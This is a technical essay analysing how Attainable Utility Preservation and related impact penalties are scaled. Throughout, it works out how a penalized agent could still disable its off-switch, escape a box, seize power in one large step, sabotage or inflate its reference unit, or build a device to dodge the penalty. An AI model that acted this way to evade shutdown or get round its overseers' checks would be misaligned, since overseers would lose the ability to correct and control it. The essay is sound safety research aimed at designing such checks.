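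Absolute measures also make the system's behaviour easier to check. Trainers can tell whether an AI's choices fit the intended degree of absolute risk aversion without knowing how much wealth it believes it has. Likewise, an auditor could calculate an absolute side-effect penalty from the change alone, whereas the no-op scale also requires an estimate of everything the agent could attain. Risk aversion and side-effect penalties are different mechanisms, so Forethought's case doesn't settle how to scale AUP, but both raise the question of whether an agent's restraint should depend on its wealth.

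The proportional measure is hardest to defend when the harm falls on someone else. Suppose an agent takes 100 of a person's 200 units. The person loses half of what they had, however much the agent already owned. But because the penalty is scaled by the agent's own resources, it is 1 if the agent started with 100 units and about 0.01 if it started with 9,900.

Removing the scale would make the two penalties equal, but they would still measure the agent's abilities, not the victim's. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make this criticism of AUP and propose measuring each human's power directly. They estimate how likely a person is to attain each of many possible goals, discounting goals that take longer to reach, and combine the results on a logarithmic scale. A person who can reliably attain any one of *k* goals has log₂ k bits of power.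 If the theft halves the number of goals the victim can attain, the victim loses one bit, whether the thief was rich or poor.

Because of the logarithm, this measure also treats changes as proportions, but of what the affected person had. Heitzig and Potham derive the logarithm partly from the requirement that power add up across independent situations. For example, someone with 4 options (2 bits) in one situation and 8 options (3 bits) in another has 32 combinations (5 bits). When they combine the power of several people, they give extra weight to those who have least, and they require that some losses to one person cannot be made up by any gain to another who started out equally powerful.

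Their agent tries to increase human power instead of being penalized for changing its own, so a designer can't simply use this measure as AUP's new denominator. The measure also requires a model of how people behave when they pursue different goals. AUP doesn't require one because it uses the agent's own abilities as a stand-in for what people care about. That stand-in is least reliable when the agent gains at other people's expense.

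## When the auxiliary goal is almost fully attainable already

The penalty can also shrink because the agent can already attain almost all of the auxiliary goal. Even a large increase in power then barely changes its attainable utility, so the raw penalty is small even before normalization.

Attainable utility often has a ceiling. If a goal's reward is at most 1 per step, its attainable utility cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at γ = 0.996, so every auxiliary goal in the gridworld experiments had a ceiling. Turner and colleagues prove a similar limit for their formal measure of power, which is expressed as reward per step. Power cannot exceed the average, across goals, of the reward in each goal's best state, and it reaches that limit if the agent can move to any state in one step and stay there.

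Power approaches this limit slowly. Suppose an agent can pick any of *n* states to stay in forever, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of *n* such numbers averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one state, 0.9 for nine, and 0.99 for 99. The goal with a ceiling in the running example, r/(r + 100), follows the same curve if every 100 units count as one state.

### Survival and the box

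Turner illustrated the ceiling with a survival goal, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on and 0 otherwise. He considers it a good proxy for power, since accumulating resources and preventing shutdown both help an agent stay on. But an agent that is already very likely to stay on can become much more powerful without improving its chances much.

The table uses invented numbers and a discount factor γ of 0.996. Even the best policy leaves some risk of shutdown at every step, and an action then reduces that risk to a tenth.

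| Risk of shutdown per step | Attainable utility | Share of the ceiling | Scaled penalty for making the risk ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200.2 | 0.801 | 0.219 |
| 0.01% | 243.9 | 0.976 | 0.022 |
| 0.001% | 249.4 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

An agent that seized the local power grid to get rid of the last 0.01% of risk would receive a scaled penalty of only 0.025.

Turner's other illustration is a superintelligent agent in a box, which can affect the world only through a narrow channel such as a text conversation. He argues that the box would barely lower the agent's attainable utility, because a near-optimal plan would get it out. He therefore asks whether anything short of shutdown would change such an agent's optimal power much.

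Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 per step outside the box and nothing inside, and the best plan takes ten steps to get out. The delay lowers attainable utility from 250 to about 240, so the agent can already attain 96% of the maximum while still in the box. Each step of the escape gains only the utility that waiting one more step would have lost, about 0.4%. The total scaled penalty for all ten steps is about 0.04.

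This last result doesn't require a ceiling. If life outside the box were worth 250 million points, each step would still have a scaled penalty of 0.4%, because optimal value already includes the escape. Rob Miles raised this problem after Turner's talk. In the survival example, by contrast, the safer position is available only through the action, and the penalty is small because the agent has little left to gain.

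### Is the last stretch more dangerous?

Turner thinks that going from 0.5 to 0.9 of a goal's ceiling takes much less additional power than going from 0.9 to 0.99. An agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by making itself more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power away from people. He offers no proof or experiment to support this conjecture.

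The running example fits the part of the conjecture about quantity, since the agent needs 800 more units to get from 0.5 to 0.9 and 9,000 more to get from 0.9 to 0.99, but it doesn't show that those units belong to anybody. The survival goal makes the rest of the conjecture plausible. Once an agent has backup power and spare parts, the most likely remaining cause of shutdown is a person switching it off, and the agent can remove that risk only by taking away the person's ability to do so. For the goal of keeping one room clean, though, getting from 0.9 to 0.99 might just take a better vacuum cleaner.

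If Turner is right, the no-op scale can deter an agent from harmless increases in power but still allow the dangerous ones. Suppose the primary reward measures the same thing as the auxiliary goal, on the same scale from 0 to 1, so any increase in attainable utility adds an equal amount of reward. At λ = 0.67, moving from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 0.4 and incurs a penalty of 0.54, so the agent declines. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 gains 0.09 and incurs a penalty of 0.067, so it goes ahead. In general, this agent seeks more power whenever its attainable utility is above λ.

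### Separating the ceiling from the denominator

As an agent's attainable utility nears its maximum, changes in that utility get smaller and the no-op value in the denominator gets larger. Both effects lower the scaled penalty, but usually by very different amounts.

Raising attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a raw penalty of 0.4 and a scaled penalty of 0.8. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 gives a raw penalty of 0.09 and a scaled penalty of 0.1, which is eight times smaller. The ceiling on attainable utility accounts for a factor of 4.4 (0.4/0.09), and the larger starting value in the denominator accounts for a factor of 1.8 (0.9/0.5).

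The imbalance is far greater when the agent acquires a fixed 100 units, as in the running example:

| Units held | Raw penalty | No-op scale | Scaled penalty | Scaled penalty for the goal without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 900 | 0.0091 | 0.9 | 0.0101 | 0.111 |
| 9,900 | 0.000099 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

For the goal with a ceiling, the scaled penalty falls about 3,300-fold from the poorest agent to the richest. The ceiling contributes a factor of about 1,700 and the denominator a factor of less than 2. For the goal without a ceiling, the denominator causes the entire 99-fold fall. With the ceiling, the scaled penalty is 10,000/(r(r + 200)), so each doubling of a large *r* divides it by about four, compared with two without the ceiling.

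Replacing the no-op scale with a fixed number would do little here, because a denominator that starts at 0.5 cannot double. A scale that shrinks near the ceiling, as the impact of a small reference action does, could offset much more.

### Gains become cheap while total loss still costs λ

Let *v* be the agent's attainable utility after a no-op, for a single goal with a ceiling of 1. The largest possible gain takes it from *v* to 1, so the raw penalty is 1 − v and the cost in reward is at most

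λ × (1 − v)/v = λ × (1/v − 1)

The penalty for losing all attainable utility is still λ, whatever the value of *v*. The maximum penalty for a gain falls as *v* rises. It is 3λ when *v* is 0.25, λ at 0.5, about 0.11λ at 0.9, and about 0.0101λ at 0.99.

Near a ceiling, the penalty for losing power can be far larger than the penalty for gaining it, which is the opposite of what happens without a ceiling. This is a bad property for a method meant to discourage the agent from accumulating power.

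Raising λ does not solve the problem. Suppose an agent's attainable utility for the auxiliary goal is 0.99, and an action that earns 0.05 of primary reward would raise it to the maximum of 1. To deter that action, λ would have to exceed 4.95. The agent would then lose more than 4.95 for ending an episode, so it would never finish a task worth 1.

Growing in small steps reduces the penalty further. The total penalty for getting from *v* to the ceiling is then λ × ln(1/v), which is 0.69λ from a starting point of 0.5, however many units the agent acquires. This limit on the penalty also removes the buffer between reasonable and catastrophic plans. If a reasonable plan has a scaled penalty of 0.1 and the agent starts at 0.9, the penalty for unlimited growth is at most 1.1 times that of the reasonable plan. Turner's example assumed a ratio of at least 10.

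### The off-switch calculation

In the earlier example of an agent that has two steps to disable its off-switch, attainable utility has a ceiling and the comparison is too short. With survival as the only auxiliary goal, Turner and colleagues put the agent's attainable utility at 1/(1 − γ) if it disables the switch immediately and γ/(1 − γ) if it waits one step.

At γ = 0.996, these values are 250 and 249. The raw penalty for disabling the switch is 1 and the scaled penalty is 1/249, so the action lowers the agent's reward by 0.4% of λ, or 0.0027 at λ = 0.67. The agent is one step from shutdown, yet its attainable utility after waiting is 99.6% of the maximum.

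Even a raw penalty of 1 may be too high. The figure of 249 leaves out the reward for the step on which the agent waits, although the agent is still on then. Counting that reward makes both values 250 and the penalty zero.

Comparing longer stretches of inaction raises the raw penalty to roughly 250, because doing nothing throughout now ends in shutdown. Dividing by the one-step no-op value of 249 gives about 1, so the final penalty for disabling the switch is about λ, roughly 250 times as large as before.

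This roughly explains why the planning version of AUP passed the Correction test at λ = 0.67. The agent receives a penalty of about 0.67 for disabling the switch and about another 0.67 for reaching the goal, because that ends the episode. The total exceeds the reward of 1, so the agent does better by accepting shutdown. The designer has to keep the one-step value in the denominator, because after longer inaction the agent is off, and a scale based on that outcome would be close to zero.

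Longer comparisons help only if the effects of inaction appear before the comparison ends. A ten-minute window would include a shutdown due in five minutes, but might miss one due tomorrow. In the interview with Filan, Turner described a version he had considered in 2018. In it, "inaction" meant pressing a button that asks engineers to inspect the agent's plan, then doing nothing for a month or two. If the engineers disliked the plan, they would shut the agent down, and the penalty would reflect the large drop in its power. By the interview, he had become more pessimistic about using AUP for such capable agents.

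The boxed agent shows another limit. It can wait ten minutes, or a week, and still escape afterwards, so its attainable utility is close to the maximum in both branches of the comparison.

### Harm that the agent's own measure misses

The penalty for theft is even smaller when the auxiliary goal has a ceiling. If an agent with 9,900 units takes 100 of a person's 200, the scaled penalty is 0.0001 for a goal with a ceiling and about 0.01 for one without. If the agent destroyed the units instead, and would never have used them itself, it would receive no penalty.

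Turner also described how an agent could cap its own attainable utility for survival. The agent builds a machine that monitors its behaviour and, if the agent ever starts to pursue the survival goal, intervenes to hold it to the level of survival it could originally attain. Its attainable utility for survival then stays the same, however much power it gains for its real task.

When Filan asked why AUP measures the robot's abilities and not people's, Turner answered that people's possible actions are hard to quantify. He also suggested that the robot's abilities should be informative, because if people can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how badly things can go for them. He acknowledged that the two kinds of ability can differ, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person. The condition about correction matters more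 when the agent's attainable utility is near its ceiling. The agent can then take away people's ability to correct it for almost no penalty, and once it has done so, its high attainable utility no longer limits how badly things can go for them.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how easily an AI assistant can harm bystanders. They generated 400 small gridworlds, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that learns to help the user. They measured how much the bystander's next three actions affected the outcome, compared with when the assistant acted at random. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. The highest figure came from assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. In the worst layout they examined,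 the assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

None of these assistants had an AUP penalty, so the results don't show how often AUP would have prevented the harm. AUP probably wouldn't have helped in one layout, where the bystander starts in a corner behind a box. The assistant never moves the box because the user doesn't need to go there, and AUP doesn't penalize an agent for leaving things alone.

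### Choosing other auxiliary goals

In an environment with finitely many states, every auxiliary goal has a reward ceiling, but that ceiling can be far above what the agent can already attain. If the goal rewards every unit of a resource, the raw penalty is again 100 in every row of the running example. The scaled penalty still falls in inverse proportion to the agent's holdings, and this goal would outweigh any low-ceiling goal when the penalties are summed.

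Alternatively, the designer can keep the goal and measure *v*/(1 − *v*) instead of *v*. This turns 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 into 1, 9 and 99, which are proportional to the units held. The designer has to know the ceiling exactly, though, and errors near it are magnified. If the true value is 0.99 and the estimate is off by up to 0.005, the result can be anywhere from 66 to 199.

If the auxiliary goal is harder to achieve, the problem appears only once the agent is more powerful. If the second goal in the running example becomes r/(r + 10,000), an agent needs 10,000 units to get halfway to the ceiling. The scaled penalties for acquiring 100 units become 0.98, 0.101 and 0.005, so the richest agent receives about 50 times the penalty it did before. But an agent with 990,000 units can again attain 0.99. The designer therefore has to guess how powerful the agent could become, and this guess matters most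 for the agents whose abilities are hardest to foresee.

Hard goals are also difficult to learn, because an agent that explores at random rarely achieves them. While its estimates are close to zero, a small error changes the scaled penalty a lot. A set of goals that vary widely in difficulty would probably work better than a single hard one, provided the designer divides the change in each goal by that goal's own no-op value, although the penalty would still measure only what the agent can do.

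### Measuring people's power instead

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) square each probability of attaining a goal before combining them into their logarithmic measure of human power. Squaring favours reliable abilities over uncertain ones. This measure also has a ceiling, since no probability can exceed 1.

The ceiling is less of a problem here, because the main worry is that people will lose power. If a person can achieve every goal with a probability of 0.99, raising those probabilities to 1 adds only 0.03 bits. Halving every probability removes 2 bits, whether the person started at 0.99 or at 0.2.

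Heitzig and Potham tested a robot with this objective in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a setting with one person and one door, but not that it would restrain a powerful agent.

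Changing the measure also gives up an advantage of AUP. With a long enough comparison, AUP penalizes an agent for disabling its off-switch, whereas an agent that values human power has a reason to protect itself, since it can't help anyone if it no longer exists. Heitzig and Potham (2026) analyse a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most parameter values, it disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless people are too likely to press one of the buttons or the robot's help is too valuable to them.

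Such a robot might also become more powerful by accident, for example by doing research that only it can understand. It might even mislead people about each other's behaviour if knowing the truth would make their goals harder to achieve. Heitzig and Potham call for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders look for ways the approach could fail.

Yang and colleagues tried a simpler objective that adds the bystander's influence to the user's. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant that maximized only the user's influence had reduced the bystander's. The combined objective increased the bystander's influence in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. This objective also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take. Much the same difficulty led Turner to measure the agent's abilities instead.

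## Dividing by the impact of making one paperclip

Before AUP used the no-op scale, it used one that shrinks along with the changes it measures. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed this earlier scale in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He thought designers had almost no chance of working out a sensible scale themselves, so he suggested they build a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip when it receives a signal. The scale, which he called ImpactUnit, is the raw penalty for sending that signal, and the agent re-estimates it at every time step.

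### A budget of N paperclips

The 2018 version scores whole plans. A primary utility function gives each plan between 0 and 1, and the agent subtracts the penalties for all the plan's steps:

score = primary utility − (sum of raw penalties) / (N × ImpactUnit)

So ImpactUnit is the scale, and 1/N serves as the penalty weight λ. The designer chooses a whole number N as the impact budget. No plan can earn more than 1, so a plan with more impact than N reference actions scores below zero, and the agent does better by doing nothing. Turner suggests starting with a small N and raising it slowly until the agent is useful. The designer then knows the maximum impact in advance, but can't tell which new plans a budget of N + 1 allows without trying it.

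The budget also has to account for past penalties. Suppose pressing a button usually earns some utility, but the agent keeps getting unlucky. If every new plan started with a full budget, the agent could keep pressing the button forever. Turner therefore subtracts the agent's past penalties from the score of any plan that involves acting, and resets their total only at the end of a long epoch, such as 100 years.

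In this idealized version, the auxiliary goals are all the utility functions a computer could calculate, with more weight on those that have short programs. An action's penalty is the larger of an immediate penalty and a long-term one, which compares attainable utilities after the agent has waited out the rest of the plan. ImpactUnit uses only the immediate penalty, because Turner wanted the unit to reflect the resources that the paperclip uses up.

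### Safeguards on the unit

Turner's safeguards make the unit smaller because a unit that is too large lets the agent make large changes within its budget, while one that is too small only makes the agent too cautious.

The chosen action might have an unusually large impact by accident, for example because the signal also sets off an alarm. Turner suggests estimating the impact of 50 similar actions and taking the smallest value that isn't zero. The agent then compares this value with those from all earlier steps and again keeps the smallest. The unit is only supposed to be at most the impact of making one paperclip.

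The agent might also inflate the unit deliberately. If it rebuilt the device so that each paperclip used 50 times as much energy, its budget would allow about 50 times as much impact. Turner assigns a flat penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to raise the unit. Since a plan can earn at most 1, such an action is never worth taking.

If the unit is zero, the agent can't divide by it. Every action except the no-op then receives the 1.01 penalty, so the agent stops, and it can signal to the designers that they should take it offline. This rule also covers an agent that is certain it will be off by the end of the epoch whatever it does. It can attain nothing after shutdown, so every action has a long-term penalty of zero and even a reckless plan looks harmless by that measure. But the paperclip's long-term penalty is zero too, which triggers the rule. (The agent has to check the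 current estimate, because the running minimum skips zeros.)

### The paint bucket

Turner illustrates the arithmetic with a small grid. The agent stands next to a bucket of paint and can do nothing, spill the paint on the neighbouring square, or enter a closet through a one-way door. The four auxiliary goals are having the square painted, having it unpainted, being in the closet and being outside it. Each is worth 1 or 0 and has a weight of one quarter. The primary goal is to have the square painted. Turner sets N to 1 and the unit to 0.5.

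| Action | Goals the agent can no longer attain | Raw penalty | Scaled penalty | Primary utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spill the paint | Unpainted square | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Enter the closet | Painted square, being outside | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent spills the paint and then does nothing.

A unit of 0.5 keeps the numbers simple, but it is not tiny, since it equals the impact of the agent permanently shutting itself in the closet. With a unit of 0.01, spilling the paint would have a scaled penalty of 25, and the agent would do it only if N were above 25.

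Turner applies the same unit to an agent that thinks a human is 95% likely to switch it off. Disabling the off-switch raises the agent's attainable utilities by 0.95 on average, so the scaled penalty is 1.9. With N = 1, no goal could make that worthwhile. But the protection also depends on the budget, since N = 3 cuts the penalty to 0.63 and a goal worth 1 could then make disabling the switch worthwhile.

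### How the unit tracks power

If making a paperclip in the running example uses up one unit of the agent's resource, it always lowers attainable utility by 1 for the goal without a ceiling. Acquiring 100 units therefore has a scaled penalty of 100 for every agent, whereas under the no-op scale the richest agent's penalty was 99 times smaller than the poorest's.

The goal with a ceiling, r/(r + 100), is a harder test:

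| Units held | Raw penalty for acquiring 100 | ImpactUnit | Scaled penalty | Scaled penalty with the no-op scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.167 | 0.0025 | 66 | 0.333 |
| 900 | 0.0091 | 0.0001 | 91 | 0.0101 |
| 9,900 | 0.000099 | 0.000001 | 99 | 0.0001 |

As the agent gets richer, the penalty falls about 3,300-fold if it is divided by the no-op scale. If it is divided by the impact of the reference action, it rises by half, because the ceiling shrinks the numerator and the denominator almost equally. For a poor agent, the hundredth unit is worth noticeably less than the first, so 100 units count as 66 paperclips. For a rich agent, all 100 are worth nearly the same, so the ratio approaches 100.

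In 2020 TurnTrout wrote that the penalty should "keep making sense" even when the absolute changes in attainable utility are small. Dividing by the impact of making one paperclip does very well by that standard. It also removes the incentive to accumulate resources just to reduce the penalty for later side effects.

If the agent looks further ahead, the impact of making one paperclip should also change, roughly in line with the impacts it is meant to scale. Turner suspected that this holds for reasonably long horizons but didn't prove it. He also thought that with an endless epoch, the long-term impact of one paperclip would probably go to zero, and the agent would stop altogether.

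### One large step is cheaper than many small ones

Under the no-op scale, an agent could reduce its total penalty by growing gradually. Dividing by the impact of the reference action instead makes gradual growth increase the total penalty when the goal has a ceiling. An agent that grows from 100 units to 9,900 in 98 purchases of 100 has a total scaled penalty of about 9,430. If it makes the same gain in a single action, its attainable utility rises by 0.49, and dividing by the initial unit of 0.0025 gives a scaled penalty of 195.

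Even unlimited growth in one step would have a scaled penalty of only 199, because attainable utility cannot rise above 1. A budget of 200 would therefore allow a complete takeover or two purchases of 100 units, but not three purchases. The takeover's penalty would cancel nearly all of the plan's utility at N = 200, but only about a fifth of it at N = 1,000. Re-estimating the unit at every step doesn't help, since the agent takes only one step. It does help to add an auxiliary goal whose utility has no upper limit, because the scaled penalty for that goal is 9,800 however the agent divides up the growth.

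The penalty for losing everything also changes. It was always λ with the no-op scale. Measured in paperclips, for the goal with a ceiling, it rises from 199 at r = 100 to about 990,000 at r = 9,900. The richest agent would need a budget that large to finish a task that ends the episode. The same budget would let it acquire anything, since no single gain from r = 9,900 measures more than 9,999.

### When the unit is too small to measure

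The unit falls from 0.0025 for the poorest agent to 0.000001 for the richest. Turner acknowledged that small denominators are generally bad in a utility function but thought them acceptable here, because the unit should vary along with the impacts it scales. This is true of exact attainable utilities, but real agents have to estimate them.

Suppose the estimated impact of an action is typically off by 0.001. At r = 100, that error is 40% of the impact of making one paperclip. At r = 9,900, it is 1,000 times the impact of making one paperclip, so a harmless action could look as bad as making 1,000 paperclips. The error could also inflate the estimated impact of making one paperclip to 0.001, and acquiring 100 units would then count as a tenth of a paperclip instead of 99 paperclips. Any error that affects the action and the no-op equally cancels out, but the remaining error would have to be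 well below one part in a million.

Taking the smallest of many estimates prevents the inflated unit but introduces a bias. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the smallest of 50 estimates averages about 0.000025, which is still 25 times too large. After 1,000 steps the agent has made 50,000 estimates, and the smallest is typically about a fortieth of the true value. The smallest estimate keeps falling as long as the agent runs, so the agent slowly becomes more cautious even if the environment never changes.

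### A minimum that never recovers

The running minimum can inflate the penalty even when every estimate is exact. Suppose the designers give an agent 9,900 units and later cut it back to 100. The current impact of making a paperclip is 0.0025 again, but the agent still divides by 0.000001. Acquiring 100 units now has a scaled penalty of about 167,000, up from 66 before the agent received the 9,900 units. Even making one paperclip counts as about 2,500 paperclips. Any budget that suited the agent before now leaves it unable to act, even if it held the 9,900 units for only a single step.

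Turner introduced the running minimum partly so that the unit would track current circumstances and not become detached from other penalties because of, say, strange beliefs about shutdown. A minimum over all past steps tracks circumstances only while the unit is falling. Using the minimum over only the last 1,000 steps would let the agent recover, but the agent could then inflate the unit by waiting for the old values to expire.

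The 1.01 penalty for raising the unit should prevent that, but it has its own problems. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one reader asked how to tell which actions raise the unit. Turner suggested counting any action that strictly increases the expected impact of the reference action. The reader replied that this would probably rule out half of all actions, which Turner called "a great point".

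In the running example, an agent with 900 units that makes one paperclip has 899 left, which raises the impact of making the next one by about 0.2%. The rule therefore forbids making the paperclip. It allows the agent to acquire 100 units, because that lowers the impact of making a paperclip. Applied strictly, the rule forbids the agent from using any units but lets it acquire any number, even though the method is meant to stop agents from gathering power.

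The running minimum prevents a higher estimate from replacing a lower one already on record, but without the rule, an agent that expects to become rich could sabotage the device beforehand. If each paperclip wasted 2,000 units by the time the agent held 9,900, making one would still have a measured impact of 0.0025, and the record would never fall. The scaled penalty for acquiring another 100 units would then be 0.04 instead of 99. The 50 similar actions offer some protection, provided the agent can't sabotage them all. A rule that ignored increases of less than 10%, say, would allow ordinary spending and still catch the sabotage, though perhaps not if the agent carried it out gradually.

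### Omnipotence and a solar system of computers

Turner also considered the Omni Test, which an impact measure passes if it would still work when the agent suddenly controlled every particle in the universe. Turner interpreted this control as the ability to switch between any two arrangements of the universe and remain omnipotent. The agent can then reverse every effect, so making a paperclip changes no attainable utility. The unit is therefore zero, every action receives the 1.01 penalty, and the agent does nothing. AUP passes, although Turner called the result trivial and unrepresentative.

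An almost omnipotent agent is more worrying. Its unit would be tiny but not zero, so the rule that stops the agent when the unit is zero would not apply. If it could undo almost anything in one step, rearranging a galaxy might reduce its attainable utilities by little more than making a paperclip does. The agent could then rearrange the galaxy within an impact budget of a few paperclips. The unit measures impact against what the agent can undo, and people may not be able to undo the same things.

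Turner's second case is an agent with a solar system's worth of computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Because the agent keeps re-estimating the unit, he expects its penalties and budget to stay roughly the same. But it might make several times as many paperclips, since it would find more efficient ways to use the budget. For example, if the device uses one unit of resource per paperclip and the agent finds a method that uses a tenth as much, a budget of 100 covers about 1,000 paperclips.

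The budget limits how much the agent's abilities change, not how much it gets done, so a more capable agent can always do more with the same N. That seems acceptable for paperclips, but whether it is safe depends on what else the agent can do with little change to its abilities.

### Is a paperclip a fair comparison?

The commenter who questioned the 1.01 rule also doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful. People might understand and accept the reference action, but any other action might make them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. ImpactUnit would not include this effect, but the long-term penalties for the other actions would.

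In the running example, suppose an action raises the probability of shutdown by 0.1 percentage points. For the goal with a ceiling, this lowers the poorest agent's attainable utility by 0.0005, or a fifth of a paperclip, and the richest agent's by 0.00099, or 990 paperclips. An agent near its ceiling would do almost nothing that its designers hadn't already approved.

Turner had noticed the effect and partly welcomed it, since it would make the agent avoid actions that people disapprove of. He conceded in reply that it might be too restrictive and said he went back and forth on whether it was good. He later reported a tentative reformulation of the long-term penalty that would remove the effect.

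The same commenter pointed out that a penalty of 1.01 on every action would meet all of Turner's criteria for an impact measure except being a "natural kind", meaning a crisp and universal concept. This is a fair criticism of the whole design, because Turner's safeguards all restrict the agent further and none ensures that it can still act. Turner replied that he had focused on ruling out bad behaviour and expected loosening the measure to be easier.

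Another commenter described a way around the penalty. An agent that could seize control in 100 steps first builds a device that monitors it. If the agent acts on every one of the next 100 steps, the device delays it by one step. If the agent does nothing for one step, it loses that step but avoids the delay. Either way, it can seize control after 101 steps, so each step of the plan appears to have no impact.

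Turner replied that building the device would itself have a large impact, because it would delay every other goal by a step, and making a paperclip would not. The commenter wasn't convinced, because a robot that moves its arm one centimetre to the left also spends a time step that most other goals could have used. If ordinary work delays other goals as much as building the device does, no choice of unit can allow the work and rule out the device. Turner answered that the unit should reflect what is normal in each setting. In a gridworld, where every useful action is a move, the reference action should also be a move.

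That answer means the designer must do some of the work that the paperclip was meant to save. If the unit is the impact of one move, the agent can walk around, but the budget also allows anything else that delays other goals by a step.

### From a reference action to a percentage

An early version of the gridworld paper, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), shows the transition from dividing by a paperclip's impact to dividing by attainable utility after a no-op. It kept ImpactUnit and N but let the designer define the unit in either of two ways. If a low-impact action is generally available, its raw penalty can serve as the unit. Otherwise, the unit can be 1% of the total attainable utility after a no-op. The experiments used the percentage, with N = 150. Dividing by 150 × 0.01 is the same as multiplying by about 0.67, which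 explains the value of λ in the later version.

Turner and colleagues analyzed a reference action only in a thought experiment, about a robot vacuum cleaner in a one-square world. The robot earns 0.5 the first time it sucks up dirt, 0.25 the second time, and half the previous amount each time after that. Its best policy is to dump the same dirt and suck it up again forever. The auxiliary goal is the same reward function, and the reference action is "stall", which forces the robot to do nothing on the next step too.

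The raw penalty for sucking up dirt shrinks as the remaining reward does, but the raw penalty for stalling is always γ times as large. The scaled penalty for sucking is therefore always 1/γ, which reduces the robot's reward by 1/(Nγ) each time. The robot stops once the next reward is smaller than 1/(Nγ). With N = 150 and γ = 0.996, it sucks up the dirt seven times, and doubling N adds only one more. The no-op scale would also give a constant penalty here, (1 − γ)/γ, so the example shows that a reference action can limit the robot's effort, but not that it does so better than the no-op scale.

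This version also differs when the unit is zero: it subtracts the raw penalty without dividing it and the agent continues, whereas the 2018 agent would have stopped. Turner and colleagues left the choice of ImpactUnit as an open question.

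## Dividing by the cost of inaction

In 2020 Turner proposed a scale that needs neither a paperclip nor any auxiliary goals. It is the cost of inaction, the expected reward an agent gives up by doing nothing for one step before acting optimally:

scale(s) = V(s) − Q(s, no-op)

Turner wanted a penalty that would still restrain an agent far more capable than people, but the no-op scale weakens the penalty as the agent becomes more powerful. The new scale was one of four changes he made to the formula.

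### Four changes to the formula

Turner starts from his "catastrophic convergence conjecture" that badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because power helps an agent achieve them. If so, an agent that doesn't want power has little reason to cause a catastrophe, and its designers can prevent one without working out what people value.

Turner first makes the primary reward the only goal in the penalty. A stand-in for power, such as survival, can stay level while the agent's real power rises sharply, as in his example of a machine that caps the agent's own prospects of survival. The agent seeks power to earn more primary reward, so Turner measures how much of that reward it could earn. The agent then can't become more able to earn primary reward without raising the measure.

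One gap might remain, because the agent maximizes the penalized reward, not the primary reward. Turner answers that the penalty only subtracts, so an agent can never expect more penalized reward than primary reward. Limiting the primary reward it could get therefore caps both. But the cap can be loose. If an agent could get 0.9 in primary reward but only 0.3 after penalties, its penalized reward could triple before reaching the cap.

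Turner then removed the current step's reward from the comparison, leaving only the values of the states that follow the action and the no-op. Suppose an agent can expect 50 points after a no-op, and it makes something worth 5 points now without changing its later prospects. With ordinary Q-values, it would incur a penalty of λ × 5/50, or 0.1λ, for doing its job. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that removing the reward is safe only if it would be safe for an agent to maximize its immediate reward and ignore the future, and Turner agreed. For example, an agent that could earn 5 points by selling the factory's fire extinguishers would incur no penalty for the sale.

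Dividing by the cost of inaction came next. It was meant to catch the last small gains near a ceiling, which Turner thought were the most dangerous. When there is little left to gain, the cost of inaction shrinks too, so dividing by it keeps the penalty from vanishing. If the cost is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, and the agent does nothing.

Finally, he stopped penalizing losses. That half of the penalty had protected auxiliary goals, which were no longer used. It would also have penalized caution, since a cautious agent often has to pass up its best opportunities, which lowers what it could earn later. The agent can now also use up a one-off reward without penalty. Finishing a task that ends the episode, which had a penalty of λ under the no-op scale, now has none.

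Let F(s, a) be the expected optimal value, in primary reward, of the state that follows action *a*. The final formula is:

penalized reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × max(F(s, a) − F(s, no-op), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

Turner considered the no-op the only arbitrary choice left, and thought a random action would work just as well, provided it didn't systematically help the agent. He later worried that an agent able to predict the random action might seek out situations where that action was nearly optimal. Averaging over all possible random actions, instead of drawing one, would remove the need to predict anything.

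### A share of the available gain

Suppose that neither the best action nor the no-op earns any immediate reward. Then V(s) is γ times the value of the state after the best action, and Q(s, no-op) is γ times the value of the state after the no-op. The cost of inaction is therefore γ times the gain in the numerator, so the scaled penalty for the best action is 1/γ, regardless of the size of the gain. At γ = 0.996, the penalty is 1.004 whether the gain is 0.4 or 0.0004. An action that achieves half the available gain has half that penalty, so the scaled penalty measures the share of the available gain that the agent takes.

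For small gains, dividing by the cost of inaction does what Turner wanted. Under the no-op scale, an agent with λ = 0.67 chose to move from 0.9 to 0.99 of its ceiling. If that move is the best one available, its penalty is now about 0.67, so the agent declines it because the gain is only 0.09.

Scaling also keeps the penalty small for large gains, which is less desirable. An agent that earns 1 point per step and is one step from shutdown can gain about 249 points by disabling its off-switch. The scaled penalty is still 1.004, so only a λ above 248 would deter it.

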